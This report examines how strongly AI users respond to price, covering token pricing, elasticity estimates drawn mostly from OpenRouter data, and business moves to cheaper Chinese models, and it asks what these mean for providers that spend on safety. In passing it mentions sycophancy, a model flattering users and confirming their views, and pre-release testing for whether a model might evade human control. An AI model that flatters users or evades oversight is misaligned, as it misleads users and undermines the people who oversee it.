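# Price sensitivity of AI users and what it means for safety-focused providers

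## What AI providers sell, how they charge, and what counts as safety

Price sensitivity is the degree to which buyers use less of a product, or switch to another, when its price rises. In artificial intelligence, it matters for safety as well as revenue. Developers spend money, staff time and computing power to make their models safe, and some of that work leaves the models slower or less useful. A company that raises prices to recover the cost may lose customers to a cheaper rival that skipped the work. The size of that risk depends on who buys AI, how they pay, and which kinds of safety benefit them.

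### Sellers and buyers

A provider is a company that develops an AI model and sells access to it. As of December 2026, three American providers lead the market. They are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). All three keep their strongest models closed, which means that customers send requests to computers that the provider or a partner runs and get answers back, without receiving a copy of the model.

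A second group of developers, mostly Chinese, releases open-weight models, whose parameters (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) other people can download. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, are two of the best known. Once the parameters are public, other companies, called hosts, can run the model on their own machines and sell access to it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes hosts of the same model competing on cost, speed and reliability, which tends to push prices down, while closed models keep higher and steadier prices because one company controls access. Competition between hosts does not always lower prices, however. When the software developer Simon Willison looked at Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, seven companies were already offering it on the marketplace OpenRouter, and most of them charged the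 same as Moonshot (Willison, 2026).

A safety-focused provider is one that presents safety as a central aim and accepts costs for it. Anthropic is the usual example. The label describes a provider's stated aims and spending, not whether its models are in fact safer.

Buyers fall roughly into consumers, software developers and large firms. Consumers use an app for their own questions and chores. Developers build a model into their own products, whose users have no say in which model is used and may not know which one it is. Large firms buy chat apps for their staff and connect models to their internal systems. They may buy directly from the provider or through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft.

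### Three ways to charge

The simplest price is zero, as in free apps that give anyone limited use of certain models. Economists would call this a subsidised price because it is below the cost of serving the customer, and investors, other customers or another line of business make up the difference.

Beyond the free app, providers sell flat monthly subscriptions. OpenAI's plans are Free, Go, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise. Kimi sells plans at $19, $39, $99 and $199 a month, and the two ChatGPT Pro plans cost $100 and $200 in October 2026, according to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026). Subscriptions usually cap use. Below the cap, another question costs the subscriber nothing, so price affects whether subscribers choose, keep or cancel a plan, but hardly affects whether they send another message.

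Developers mostly pay by the meter. They connect their software to a model through an API (application programming interface), and the provider counts the tokens that pass in each direction. A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word by the estimate in Anthropic's *Pricing*. Leaving aside extras, the bill for a request is

cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

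where both prices are per million tokens. Input is whatever the customer sends, including documents and earlier conversation. Output is what the model writes, and it costs more because, as Demirer and colleagues explain, a model can read a prompt in a single pass but has to generate its answer step by step.

Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. Its Claude Opus 5 model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so the session costs $0.25 for input and $0.375 for output, or $0.625 in total. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal rate for input tokens that repeat material the system has recently processed and stored. If 40,000 of the input tokens do so, the input cost falls from $0.25 to $0.07.

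Providers also adjust these list prices according to how quickly customers want results. Anthropic halves the price for customers who can wait, and Kimi's *Model Pricing* sets the equivalent rate at 60% of standard. Customers can also pay double for faster answers from several OpenAI and Anthropic models. These options separate buyers by price sensitivity, since only those who mind the price will accept the delay. Very large customers negotiate privately, so the list price is closer to a maximum for them.

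The distinction between subscriptions and metered pricing is also becoming less clear. Some large firms now have contracts under which OpenAI bills their employees' use of ChatGPT by the token, so the firm pays for every message, though the employee never sees the price.

### What a million tokens costs

The prices below come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. Anthropic's general price list and OpenAI's rates for large firms add prices for cheaper models. The last column shows what the coding session described above would cost at each price, with no discount for repeated material.

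| Model | Company | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Sample session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google Cloud | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google Cloud | $3.00 | $15.00 | $0.38 |
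| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (peak hours) | DeepSeek | $1.32 | $3.96 | $0.13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |

The Gemini 4 Carbon price took effect on December 1, 2026, when a half-price promotion ended. The DeepSeek figures date from September, those for Opus, Sonnet and Luna from October, and the rest from late November. DeepSeek charges half as much outside peak hours.

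OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same for their top models, and each charged $10 and $50 for its previous one. The sample session costs about an eighth as much on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on those top models. The cheapest model in the table is GPT-6 Luna, an American closed model that costs about a tenth of DeepSeek V4 Pro's peak price. A customer who finds GPT-6.2 Astra too expensive can therefore switch to a cheaper OpenAI model. Not all Chinese models are cheap. Kimi K3 launched at $3 and $15, which is what Gemini 4 Neon costs today.

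Token prices can also mislead, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so cost per completed task is a better comparison. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. The Decoder reported a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04, a gap of about 10%, although Kimi's price per output token was half of OpenAI's. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task, a far wider gap than its token price would suggest.

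### Measuring the response to price

Own-price elasticity is the percentage change in use of a product when its own price rises by 1%. A provider that sells 100 billion tokens a month at $10 per million earns $1 million in revenue. If it raises the price by 10%, to $11, and use falls by 20%, to 80 billion tokens, the elasticity is −20 ÷ 10, or −2, and revenue drops to $880,000. If use falls by only 5%, the elasticity is −0.5 and revenue grows to $1,045,000. Economists often leave off the minus sign and write these elasticities as 2 and 0.5. A price rise reduces revenue when this number is above roughly 1 and increases revenue when it is below.

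Cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in use of one product when the price of another rises by 1%. If a rival cuts its price by 20% and use of a provider's models falls from 100 billion tokens to 94 billion, a 6% drop, the elasticity is −6 divided by −20, or 0.3. A positive number means buyers treat the two products as substitutes, and a larger number means they switch more readily. A number near zero means the rival's price has little effect on their choice.

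A provider that raises its price alone to pay for a safety precaution loses sales because some customers buy less AI and others switch to competitors. If a law requires the same precaution of every provider, customers can't avoid the increase by switching, so providers lose sales mainly because customers buy less. A 5% surcharge that could ruin one company acting alone may therefore be tolerable if every provider adds it.

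How easily customers switch depends on how products differ. Under vertical differentiation, buyers agree on which product is better, and all would choose it at equal prices. Claude Fable 5.2 and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, are a clear example, since the newer model scored higher on every test given to both in the results Anthropic published. Under horizontal differentiation, buyers disagree about which product is better because their needs or tastes differ. In the same results, Fable 5.2 scored higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on a software engineering test, 69.9% to 61.2%, but lower on a test of business workflows, 51.4% to 53.9%. A software company and an insurance office could therefore sensibly choose different models.

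A provider with a vertical lead, meaning a model that nearly all buyers consider better, can charge more until a rival catches up. A horizontal difference, which appeals to some buyers and not others, can support a higher price for longer, since a customer whose work suits one model has less reason to leave over a small surcharge. Safety features can be of either kind. Accuracy is vertical because nearly everyone prefers accurate answers, while often declining risky requests is horizontal because it reassures some buyers and irritates others.

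### Private and external safety

Private safety is safety that benefits the paying user. One example is confidentiality. In May 2026, Google used what customers sent through the free tier of its developer platform to improve its products, but did not use paying customers' data for this purpose. Another example is preventing an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools) from deleting the user's files by mistake.

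External safety mainly protects people other than the customer. Anthropic screens requests to Claude Fable 5.2 for dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology, and its apps generally pass flagged requests to older, less capable models. This protects the possible victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease, few of whom are Anthropic's customers. External safety also includes testing a new model before release to find out whether it might evade human control. If this testing averts a catastrophe, everyone benefits, whether or not they are customers.

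A buyer who cares only about their own results has good reason to pay for safety that protects them, but almost none to pay for safety that protects others. A firm that can avoid $500 in expected losses by spending $100 a year on a confidentiality guarantee will buy it. But if another $100 would fund misuse safeguards that spare the world $1,000 in expected losses, spread evenly over a million people, the firm's share of the benefit is a tenth of a cent. It will decline, even though the total benefit is ten times the cost. Economists call such a benefit to outsiders a positive externality. The firm's payment might not even protect outsiders much, because an attacker whom one provider turns away can try another.

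External safety can also make the product worse for the customer. Filters meant to block dangerous biology requests sometimes block harmless ones, and Anthropic revised the filters on an earlier Fable model to reduce these false alarms. Legitimate security and life-science teams can apply for looser limits, but applying takes effort. The extra cost, delay or lost capability that comes with making a model safer is usually called the alignment tax. Sometimes the two kinds of safety conflict directly. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse, which protects outsiders but reduces the customer's confidentiality. To ease that conflict, it is introducing a system that monitors data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

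OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge about 10% more on recent models to process data in a particular region, which firms often want for privacy or legal reasons. The surcharge is for something close to private safety, and it would make little sense if nobody paid it. None of the three companies lists a similar surcharge for stronger protection of outsiders. Google does sell "Cyber Permissive" versions of two Gemini models, at the standard rate and without the promotional discount. Some customers evidently want looser limits, and those doing defensive security work may have excellent reasons.

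The line between private safety, which protects the buyer, and safety that protects others is not sharp. An agent that stays within its instructions protects its user's files and also other people's websites. A bank that could be sued over harm to third parties has a private motive to prevent that harm. Buyers also do not always want the private safety that would benefit them. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and support what they already think, leads to worse decisions, but people may enjoy it and come back.

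### From prices to a provider's choice

If a precaution adds 5% to a provider's prices, some customers will use less, and own-price elasticity measures how much less. Others will move work to a rival, and many can do so a little at a time. Some already use several providers or models in the same period, which is called multihoming. Some use routing, in which software automatically sends each request to one of several models, often the cheapest that can do the task. For these customers, switching can be as easy as changing a setting.

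Buyers' willingness to pay, the most they would give for a product or one of its features, could offset the losses. Researchers often estimate it with a discrete-choice experiment, in which people choose between products whose prices and features vary at random. Their choices show how much money each feature is worth to them. But buyers who would pay for a safer model still have to recognise one, and advertising can make an unsafe model seem safe. The actual cost of the precaution also matters, because a cheap one needs little extra revenue from customers. The provider's decision also depends on what it expects its rivals to do.

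A provider can fund external safety that none of its customers would pay for if those customers respond only weakly to price, or if its model is good enough to earn a comfortable margin. If margins are thin and customers can easily switch, the provider needs customers who value the precaution, rules that also bind its rivals, or investors willing to bear the loss.

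## How strongly AI use responds to price

Nearly all published estimates of how AI use responds to price rely on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to several hundred models through a single API and publishes each model's prices and token counts. Its customers are mostly software developers, many of them at start-ups, who can switch models by changing one line of code. The data exclude people who use ChatGPT in a browser and large firms with negotiated contracts. Because OpenRouter's customers can switch providers more easily than most buyers, their elasticities are probably larger than those of AI users in general.

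The estimates run from almost zero to nearly −2. Much of the spread comes from what each study compares.

### Hosts of the same model

Demirer and colleagues studied open-weight models that several hosts sold at different prices. They had 32,539 observations, each covering one host's sales of one model on one day, and estimated this equation:

log(tokens) = β₁ log(price) + β₂ log(speed) + β₃ log(delay) + β₄ log(context length) + fixed effects + error

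Price is the price of input tokens. Speed is the number of tokens the host produces per second, delay is the wait before the first token, and context length is the most text the host accepts at once. Because tokens and price are both in logarithms, β₁ is the own-price elasticity. Fixed effects are separate constants for each day, model or host, which remove differences unrelated to price.

With constants for days only, the elasticity was −0.55. This version understates the effect of price because it compares different models, and better models tend to both cost more and attract more use. Adding a constant for each model limits the comparison to hosts of the same model, and the estimate roughly doubled, to −1.08. Cheap and expensive hosts could still differ in ways not recorded in the data, so the preferred version has a constant for each host of each model and another for each model on each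 day. It measures whether a host sells more than usual when its price is lower than usual, relative to other hosts of that model on the same day, and it gave an elasticity of −1.11.

The standard error is 0.22, so the 95% range is about −0.7 to −1.5. This is too wide to show whether a host that raises its price gains or loses revenue.

A response of −1.11 is also surprisingly weak, because every host of a model runs the same parameters and customers could choose the cheapest. Demirer and colleagues found wide and persistent price gaps between hosts of the same model. Differences in speed and reliability may explain some of this, and customers' inattention may explain some of the rest.

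Routing software accounts for part of the response to price. OpenRouter's customers can choose a host themselves or leave the choice to the marketplace's software, which weighs price along with other attributes. A host that cuts its price may therefore gain traffic because the software redirected it. The host earns the same money whether customers or software made the choice, but when software made it, the estimate is a weaker measure of how much customers care about price.

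For a safety-focused provider, the main limitation of this elasticity is that it does not measure switching between safer and less safe models. A customer who moves from one host of a DeepSeek model to another may get different data handling, but the model is the same, with the same accuracy and trained-in refusals. Someone deciding whether to leave Claude for DeepSeek is choosing between different models, so −1.11 could overstate or understate how strongly they respond to price.

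### The GPT-5.6 discounts

A closed model usually sells at one price everywhere, so researchers have to wait for that price to change. A large change came in the summer of 2026. On July 9 OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, Sol (the most capable), Terra (mid-range) and Luna (the cheapest). From July 27 to August 14, OpenRouter's customers could buy Terra and Luna at half price. On July 30 OpenAI also cut its list prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna. After the cut, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), a million input tokens cost $2 with Terra and $0.20 with Luna, while a million output tokens cost $12 and $1.20 respectively. With both discounts, OpenRouter's customers paid 40% of the launch price for Terra and 10% for Luna, while Sol stayed at full price.

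OpenRouter published the results in August in *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Compared with the weeks before the offer, average daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra, 13.8-fold for Luna, and only 1.11-fold for Sol.

For changes this large, dividing one percentage by another gives absurd answers, so economists use logarithms:

elasticity = ln(use after ÷ use before) ÷ ln(price after ÷ price before)

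This gives ln(5.6) ÷ ln(0.4) = −1.88 for Terra and ln(13.8) ÷ ln(0.1) = −1.14 for Luna. If both models would have grown 1.11-fold without a discount, as Sol did, price accounts for only 5.6 ÷ 1.11 = 5.05-fold growth in Terra and 12.4-fold growth in Luna.

| | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Price, as a share of launch price | 40% | 10% |
| Growth in daily use | 5.6-fold | 13.8-fold |
| Implied elasticity | −1.88 | −1.14 |
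| Corrected for Sol's growth | −1.77 | −1.09 |
| Also corrected for three days at only half price | −1.84 | −1.23 |
| Approximate growth in customers' spending | 2.2-fold | 1.4-fold |

The fifth row adjusts for the first three of the nineteen days, when both models were only 50% off. The spending figures multiply the growth in use by the deeper discount, assuming that customers kept the same mix of input and output tokens.

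Luna had the smaller elasticity despite the bigger discount, possibly because price stops mattering once it is low enough. A developer who already pays almost nothing for a task has little reason to do ten times as much of it when the price falls again.

Terra and Luna together went from 0.7% of all tokens on OpenRouter to 7.8%. Competitors' models lost 5.3 percentage points of share and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so roughly three quarters of the gain came from competitors' share. Although competitors lost share, their combined token count rose slightly during the offer, even with a fall in Anthropic's. Some of the new Terra and Luna traffic must have been work that customers moved from elsewhere, and some was probably work that nobody would have paid for at the old price, but OpenRouter does not separate the two.

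More than 100,000 customers used Terra or Luna during the offer. In the six days after it ended, about 32% of them used one of the models again, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before. The end of the offer doubled the prices these customers paid, but both models still cost less than at launch because OpenAI's list-price cuts remained in force. Luna cost a fifth of its original price.

Meanwhile, daily token volume for the two models was 1.38 times higher than during the discount, even though the price had doubled and most customers had left. OpenRouter (2026) explained on X that this was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large accounts. If a few accounts can outweigh the loss of tens of thousands of customers, they may also have contributed much of the original surge. The elasticities measure how token volume responded to price, and the typical customer may have behaved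 quite differently.

Some of Terra and Luna's growth may also have come from their novelty. They were less than three weeks old when the offer began, and use of a new model normally climbs for a while after release. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that a leading new model's share of an application's tokens typically peaks after about four weeks, which falls in the middle of the offer. Sol launched on the same day as Terra and Luna and barely grew, which suggests that novelty was not the main cause. But Sol is an imperfect comparison. Some of its customers may have switched to Terra and Luna, which are cheaper, in which case 1.11 understates how much those two models would have grown without the offer. OpenAI also made Sol faster on July 30, which could have increased its use.

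The best evidence for a real price effect is that Sol's use jumped immediately when it received its own 50% discount on August 17. That discount also made the six-day follow-up harder to interpret, since some former Terra and Luna customers may have switched to Sol.

A temporary offer may not predict the effect of a permanent price change either. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out that customers cannot store or resell tokens, so nobody was stockpiling. They can still bring work forward. A company that planned to summarise its archive in October could have done it in August while the price was low.

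### Comparing different models

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, finds a much weaker relationship between price and use. Across models, a 10% lower average price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Read as an elasticity, that is about −0.06. The study concludes that demand is relatively insensitive to price.

The line cannot support that conclusion, because it ignores quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash in these data, yet customers used it about one and a half times as much. Many customers evidently thought Claude was better for their work, but we can't infer from this what they would have done if Anthropic had raised its price. Qwen 2 7B cost only about five cents per million tokens and attracted little use, presumably because newer models had overtaken it. The same distortion pulled Demirer and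 colleagues' simplest estimate towards zero, and the line does even less to correct for it.

In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, an honours thesis from New York University's Stern School of Business, Lisk (2026) tried to correct for quality. The thesis covers 27 weeks from August 2025 to February 2026. Individual models' prices hardly moved, so Lisk combined each company's models into flagship, balanced and value groups and treated each group as one product. A group's average price moves more, but partly because customers shift between the models inside it. Lisk uses statistical corrections to deal with this.

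Lisk used a nested logit model, in which each customer chooses one of the available products or none of them (the outside option). The model divides the products into two nests, open-weight and proprietary, and allows customers to switch more readily within a nest than between nests. Lisk estimated an average own-price elasticity of −0.78.

The cross-price elasticities are more informative. When one product's price rises by 10%, use of another product in the same group rises by about 1.3% on average, while use of a product in the other group rises by less than 0.1%, a ratio of about 15 to 1. If a closed provider such as Anthropic raised its price slightly, the customers it lost would therefore go mainly to OpenAI or Google, and few would go to DeepSeek. This fits a puzzling finding by Demirer and colleagues that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones with similar test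 scores but still had less than 30% of the tokens by the end of 2025. Some firms have nevertheless moved work to cheaper Chinese models, and Lisk's average could hide large differences between kinds of work.

Lisk's elasticity estimate of −0.78 is less reliable than the 15-to-1 ratio. OpenRouter's data don't show how much AI use takes place elsewhere, so Lisk assumed that the whole market was twice the size of the observed one. With a multiple of 1.5, the elasticity becomes −1.10, and with a multiple of 3, the model breaks down. The ratio barely changed between multiples of 1.5 and 2, though it also became unstable at higher multiples.

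Zhang and colleagues used a longer record, covering 261 model versions between February 2024 and May 2026, and a better measure of capability, drawn from dozens of tests. After adjusting for capability, speed, context length and developer, they found an own-price elasticity of about −0.7 for the typical version. They also tried to use DeepSeek's very cheap releases of January 2025 as a natural experiment. But when they applied the same method to 26 eight-week periods, they got similar estimates in all of them, including periods when nothing unusual had happened. They concluded that they were measuring the ordinary difference in use between cheap and expensive models of similar capability. If expensive models have advantages that the tests don't measure, such as reliability, the true elasticity is more negative than −0.7.

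These estimates may be too small for another reason. A company whose product has an elasticity between 0 and −1 could raise its price, collect more revenue and serve fewer tokens, which would also cut its costs. No company trying to maximise its profit today would leave its price there. Lisk suggests that AI companies may be deliberately keeping prices low to win customers who will later find it hard to leave. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated elasticity from profit margins. Under standard pricing theory, a product's margin equals 1 divided by the size of its elasticity, so a 73% margin implies an elasticity of about −1.4. Allowing for sales that shift among a company's own models changes the estimate to nearly −1.9.

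The 73% margin is a rough figure. It is the median gap between what open-weight developers charge for their own models and what the cheapest outside host charges for the same models. The gap was 83% for Alibaba and 10% for DeepSeek, and nobody outside the closed providers can observe their margins. Both explanations could be partly right. The evidence can't narrow the elasticity for one model among many much beyond a range of −0.7 to −2.

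### Slow and fast responses

AI use also seems to respond more strongly to a price change as time passes. Zhang and colleagues studied 23 price changes of at least 10% for closed models. The implied elasticity was only −0.06 after one week, but reached −0.63 after eight weeks and −0.89 after twelve. These figures are only indicative, because they have wide margins of error and the models' shares had already started to shift before the prices changed. But they fit a separate estimate that customers take about five and a half weeks to make half of their adjustment to a change in the market. Before switching, a developer has to test the new model on its own work and often rewrite prompts or code.

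By contrast, use of Terra and Luna surged as soon as the discount began. The size of the discount may explain this. Testing and switching take a developer roughly the same effort whether the saving is 5% or 90%, so a small saving may not be worth the trouble. OpenRouter also publicised the offer, and many developers were probably trying out the GPT-5.6 models anyway. If these explanations are right, elasticities from a 60% or 90% discount will overstate how much use falls when a provider raises its price by 5%.

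Over several years, AI use could respond to price much more than any of these studies measured. Cheaper AI can make new products viable, and a firm that ignores one month's price change may reorganise a department after prices have fallen for several years. Demirer and colleagues raise this possibility because their estimates rest on short-run price movements.

### One product and the whole market

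All the elasticities above describe a product whose price changes while its rivals' prices stay put. When every price rises by 1% together, the net effect on a product's use is

own-price elasticity + sum of the cross-price elasticities with respect to rivals' prices

Rivals' higher prices send some customers back, so the total is closer to zero than the own-price elasticity alone.

Lisk's estimates imply an elasticity of about −0.11 for all the products together, about a seventh of the −0.78 for a single product. In the nested logit, raising every price by the same percentage does not change how attractive the products are relative to one another, so they lose customers only to the outside option. The combined elasticity is therefore the model's price coefficient times the outside option's share, or −0.211 × 0.5. Lisk does not report this figure, and it depends directly on the assumption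 that the outside option has half the market.

The gap roughly measures the advantage of a rule that binds every provider. It also means that a price war can move a lot of business between companies without changing total AI use much, at least at first.

### Does cheaper AI raise total spending?

In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper steam power. The AI version of the Jevons paradox is the claim that as models become cheaper to run, people will use so many more tokens that total spending, computing power and electricity use will all rise.

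According to Demirer and colleagues, if competition keeps price equal to cost, a fall in cost raises total spending only when the elasticity of the whole market is more negative than −1. If the price halves and the elasticity is −0.7, use rises to 1.62 times its earlier level and spending falls by 19%. With an elasticity of −1.5, use rises to 2.83 times its earlier level and spending rises by 41%.

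Their estimate of −1.11 is slightly beyond −1, but it applies to individual hosts, and the elasticity of the whole market must be smaller. They therefore concluded that a Jevons effect was unlikely in the short run. The GPT-5.6 discounts do not overturn this conclusion. Customers spent more on Terra and Luna, but some of that money would otherwise have gone to other models. A Jevons effect requires total spending across all models to rise, and OpenRouter published no figure for that.

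The long-run record looks more favourable to the paradox. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71% a year between early 2024 and October 2026. Over the same period, weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew from 12 billion tokens to 164 trillion. OpenRouter was gaining customers quickly, so the providers' own revenues are a better guide to total spending. Those grew about threefold a year at OpenAI and four-and-a-half-fold at Anthropic. If falling prices had caused all of that growth, the long-run elasticity would be around −2.

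Falling prices almost certainly did not cause all of the growth in AI use. New models could do things that no earlier model could do at any price, and millions of people heard about AI and tried it. Customers also often switched to better models instead of keeping the same capability and spending less. As a result, the average price they paid per token fell by 17% a year, far less than the price of a given level of capability.

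The growth of agents makes it even harder to tell how strongly AI use responds to price. Among coding agents on OpenRouter, the average request grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. Cheaper tokens probably encouraged this, but better agents can also make use of more text. Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate how price affects the length of requests, but could not establish whether the effect was positive or negative. *State of AI* reports signs of a Jevons effect in the heavy use of cheap, fast models, but does not test for one. Total spending has clearly risen while prices fell, but how much of the rise is due to price is unknown.

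### What a 5% price rise would cost

The table applies the main estimates to a hypothetical provider that raises its prices by 5% to pay for a new safety precaution.

| Source | What changes price | Elasticity | Change in use | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, Terra | One closed model | −1.77 | −8.3% | −3.7% |
| Demirer and colleagues | One host of an open-weight model | −1.11 | −5.3% | −0.5% |
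| OpenRouter, Luna | One closed model | −1.09 | −5.2% | −0.4% |
| Lisk | One company's models in one tier | −0.78 | −3.7% | +1.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | One model version | −0.7 | −3.4% | +1.5% |
| Implied by Lisk | Every product at once | −0.11 | −0.5% | +4.4% |

The Terra and Luna rows use the figures corrected for Sol's growth. If the extra 5% exactly covers the cost of the precaution, the provider keeps the same margin on each token, and its gross profit falls by the same percentage as use of its models. Acting alone would therefore cost it between 3% and 8% of gross profit on this kind of business. A provider with healthy margins could survive that loss. Its subscribers and large corporate customers might react less, though none of these studies measured those groups.

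Falling behind in capability looks far more dangerous for a provider than charging more. In Zhang and colleagues' main estimate, a model that is one standard deviation more capable has about 15 times the share of a rival at the same price, while halving a model's price multiplies its share by only 1.6. By the same estimate, a model with a small share would lose about 24% of its use if it fell a tenth of a standard deviation behind. The best available models improve by about one standard deviation a year, so a tenth is roughly five weeks of progress. A provider whose safety testing always delayed its releases by five weeks could lose several times as many customers as one that charged 5% more.

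That comparison may overstate the effect of capability, because capable models may also have other strengths that the tests do not capture. The effect was strongest in programming, which accounts for about half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies. For trivia questions it was about a sixth as large, and a five-week lag would reduce a model's use by only about 5%.

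## Which business work moves to cheaper models and which stays

A company may insist on an expensive model for programming but hardly care which model answers simple questions. Business buyers therefore tend to choose a model for each task, and much of the switching to cheaper models happens inside companies that remain customers of Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Buying habits in 2025

In 2025 most business users chose closed models over open ones that seemed to be better value. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models handled 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter in an average month, although they cost about six times as much as open models. Because of that price gap, closed models took more than 95% of the revenue. They led on the main benchmarks (standard tests of ability) by only about 10%, and open models usually caught up within three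 to six months.

Many customers even used a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on the tests. Nagle and Yue calculated that average prices would have fallen by more than 70% if these customers had switched. Across the whole market, switching would have saved buyers about $24.8 billion in 2025, but this is a large extrapolation because OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. The calculation also assumes that buyers should care only about price per token and test scores, which Nagle and Yue did not believe. They suggested that switching costs, brand trust or reluctance to use foreign models might explain the behaviour, but they could not separate these causes.

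Customers often changed models, but within one company's range. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released a new version of Sonnet, its mid-priced Claude model, the new version mainly drew use from older Sonnets and barely affected other companies' models. They also found that the share of firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of the firms using more than one model still gave over 90% of their use to a single model, which suggests that they were trying out alternatives more than dividing work between them.

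### The turn to Chinese models in 2026

On OpenRouter, this pattern broke down early in 2026. In the first half of 2025, Chinese models processed 4.5% of the tokens that American companies bought there. According to CNBC figures quoted by Human Progress, the share stayed above 30% in every week from February 8, 2026, and went as high as 46%. Fortune (2026) reported that it had reached a record 58% by mid-July.

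Those are shares of tokens, and tokens from Chinese models are cheap. If the sixfold price gap of 2025 still applied, Chinese models' 58% of tokens would bring in about 19% of revenue. Some of those tokens also came from new work that had never been run on an American model.

Lindy is the best-known company to have switched completely. It has about 25 employees in San Francisco and sells AI assistants that manage email and calendars. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, says in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* that Lindy was paying Anthropic more than it paid its staff. In June 2026 Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, which Crivello called "a very, very simple business decision". He said the model was ten times cheaper.

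Larger companies have mostly moved particular jobs to cheaper models. Thomson Reuters used to run some of its document review on Claude but now uses its own model, built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, according to Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*. Harvey, a legal technology company, used to customise closed American models. It has now trained its own model from Kimi K3, and that model outperformed both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash's technology chief, Andy Fang, said a Moonshot model was "better quality" as well as cheaper. The Financial Times also named Airbnb and Siemens among the companies adopting Chinese AI, according to ThePrint.

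Price was only part of the attraction for Thomson Reuters and Harvey. They could also download the models' parameters and train them further for their own line of work. A closed provider that matched the price of Qwen or Kimi might still have lost this business.

### Businesses beyond OpenRouter

OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to shop around, and data from Ramp, which issues corporate cards and tracks spending, show a much smaller shift. In June 2026, only 5.8% of the AI-buying businesses in its data paid for a platform like OpenRouter, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. The median business in that group spent $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times as much as the median AI-buying business.

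Nearly all of these firms still paid the big American providers, with 93.2% paying Anthropic and 85.8% paying OpenAI. Ramp concludes that cheaper models are letting these firms do more with AI and are not replacing the established providers. The figures can't quite establish that, because a firm that moved four fifths of its work from Claude to DeepSeek would still count as an Anthropic customer. Ramp's measure also misses companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

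*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports that by October 56.8% of all businesses in the data paid for AI, with 44.8% paying Anthropic and 40.6% paying OpenAI. The last two figures add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses, or half of those that bought AI, must have paid both companies. These firms already have accounts with two leading providers, which makes it easier to move work from one to the other.

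An index of more than 10,000 large organisations from Databricks, which sells them data software, shows firms using more providers and open-weight models gaining ground between July and November 2026, as Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reported. The rise in providers is partly an artefact of how Databricks counts them. It includes every provider a company has used since July 20, so a company that tried a second one for a day in July still counts as using two in November.

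Companies achieve much of the saving without changing provider. Executives told the Financial Times that they had capped usage, asked staff to match the tool to the task and moved to older, cheaper models, according to PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026). Uber, which spent its annual AI budget in about a quarter, now limits spending on some tools. The lowest limit is $1,500 a month, according to a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting, IT之家's *AI账单失控后DeepSeek成香饽饽，部分美国企业已100%切换* (2026).

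Other companies have made a cheaper model the default for all staff. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* attributes the growth in token volume mainly to mid-range American models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet. Partly as a result, the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by September. Kharazian reported a further 21% fall in one month that autumn.

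It matters for safety whether a customer switches to a cheaper model from the same provider or leaves for another provider. A firm that replaces Claude Fable with Claude Sonnet pays Anthropic less, but its work still runs on a model that Anthropic trained and monitors. When Lindy moved to DeepSeek, Anthropic lost the revenue and any influence over how the model behaves.

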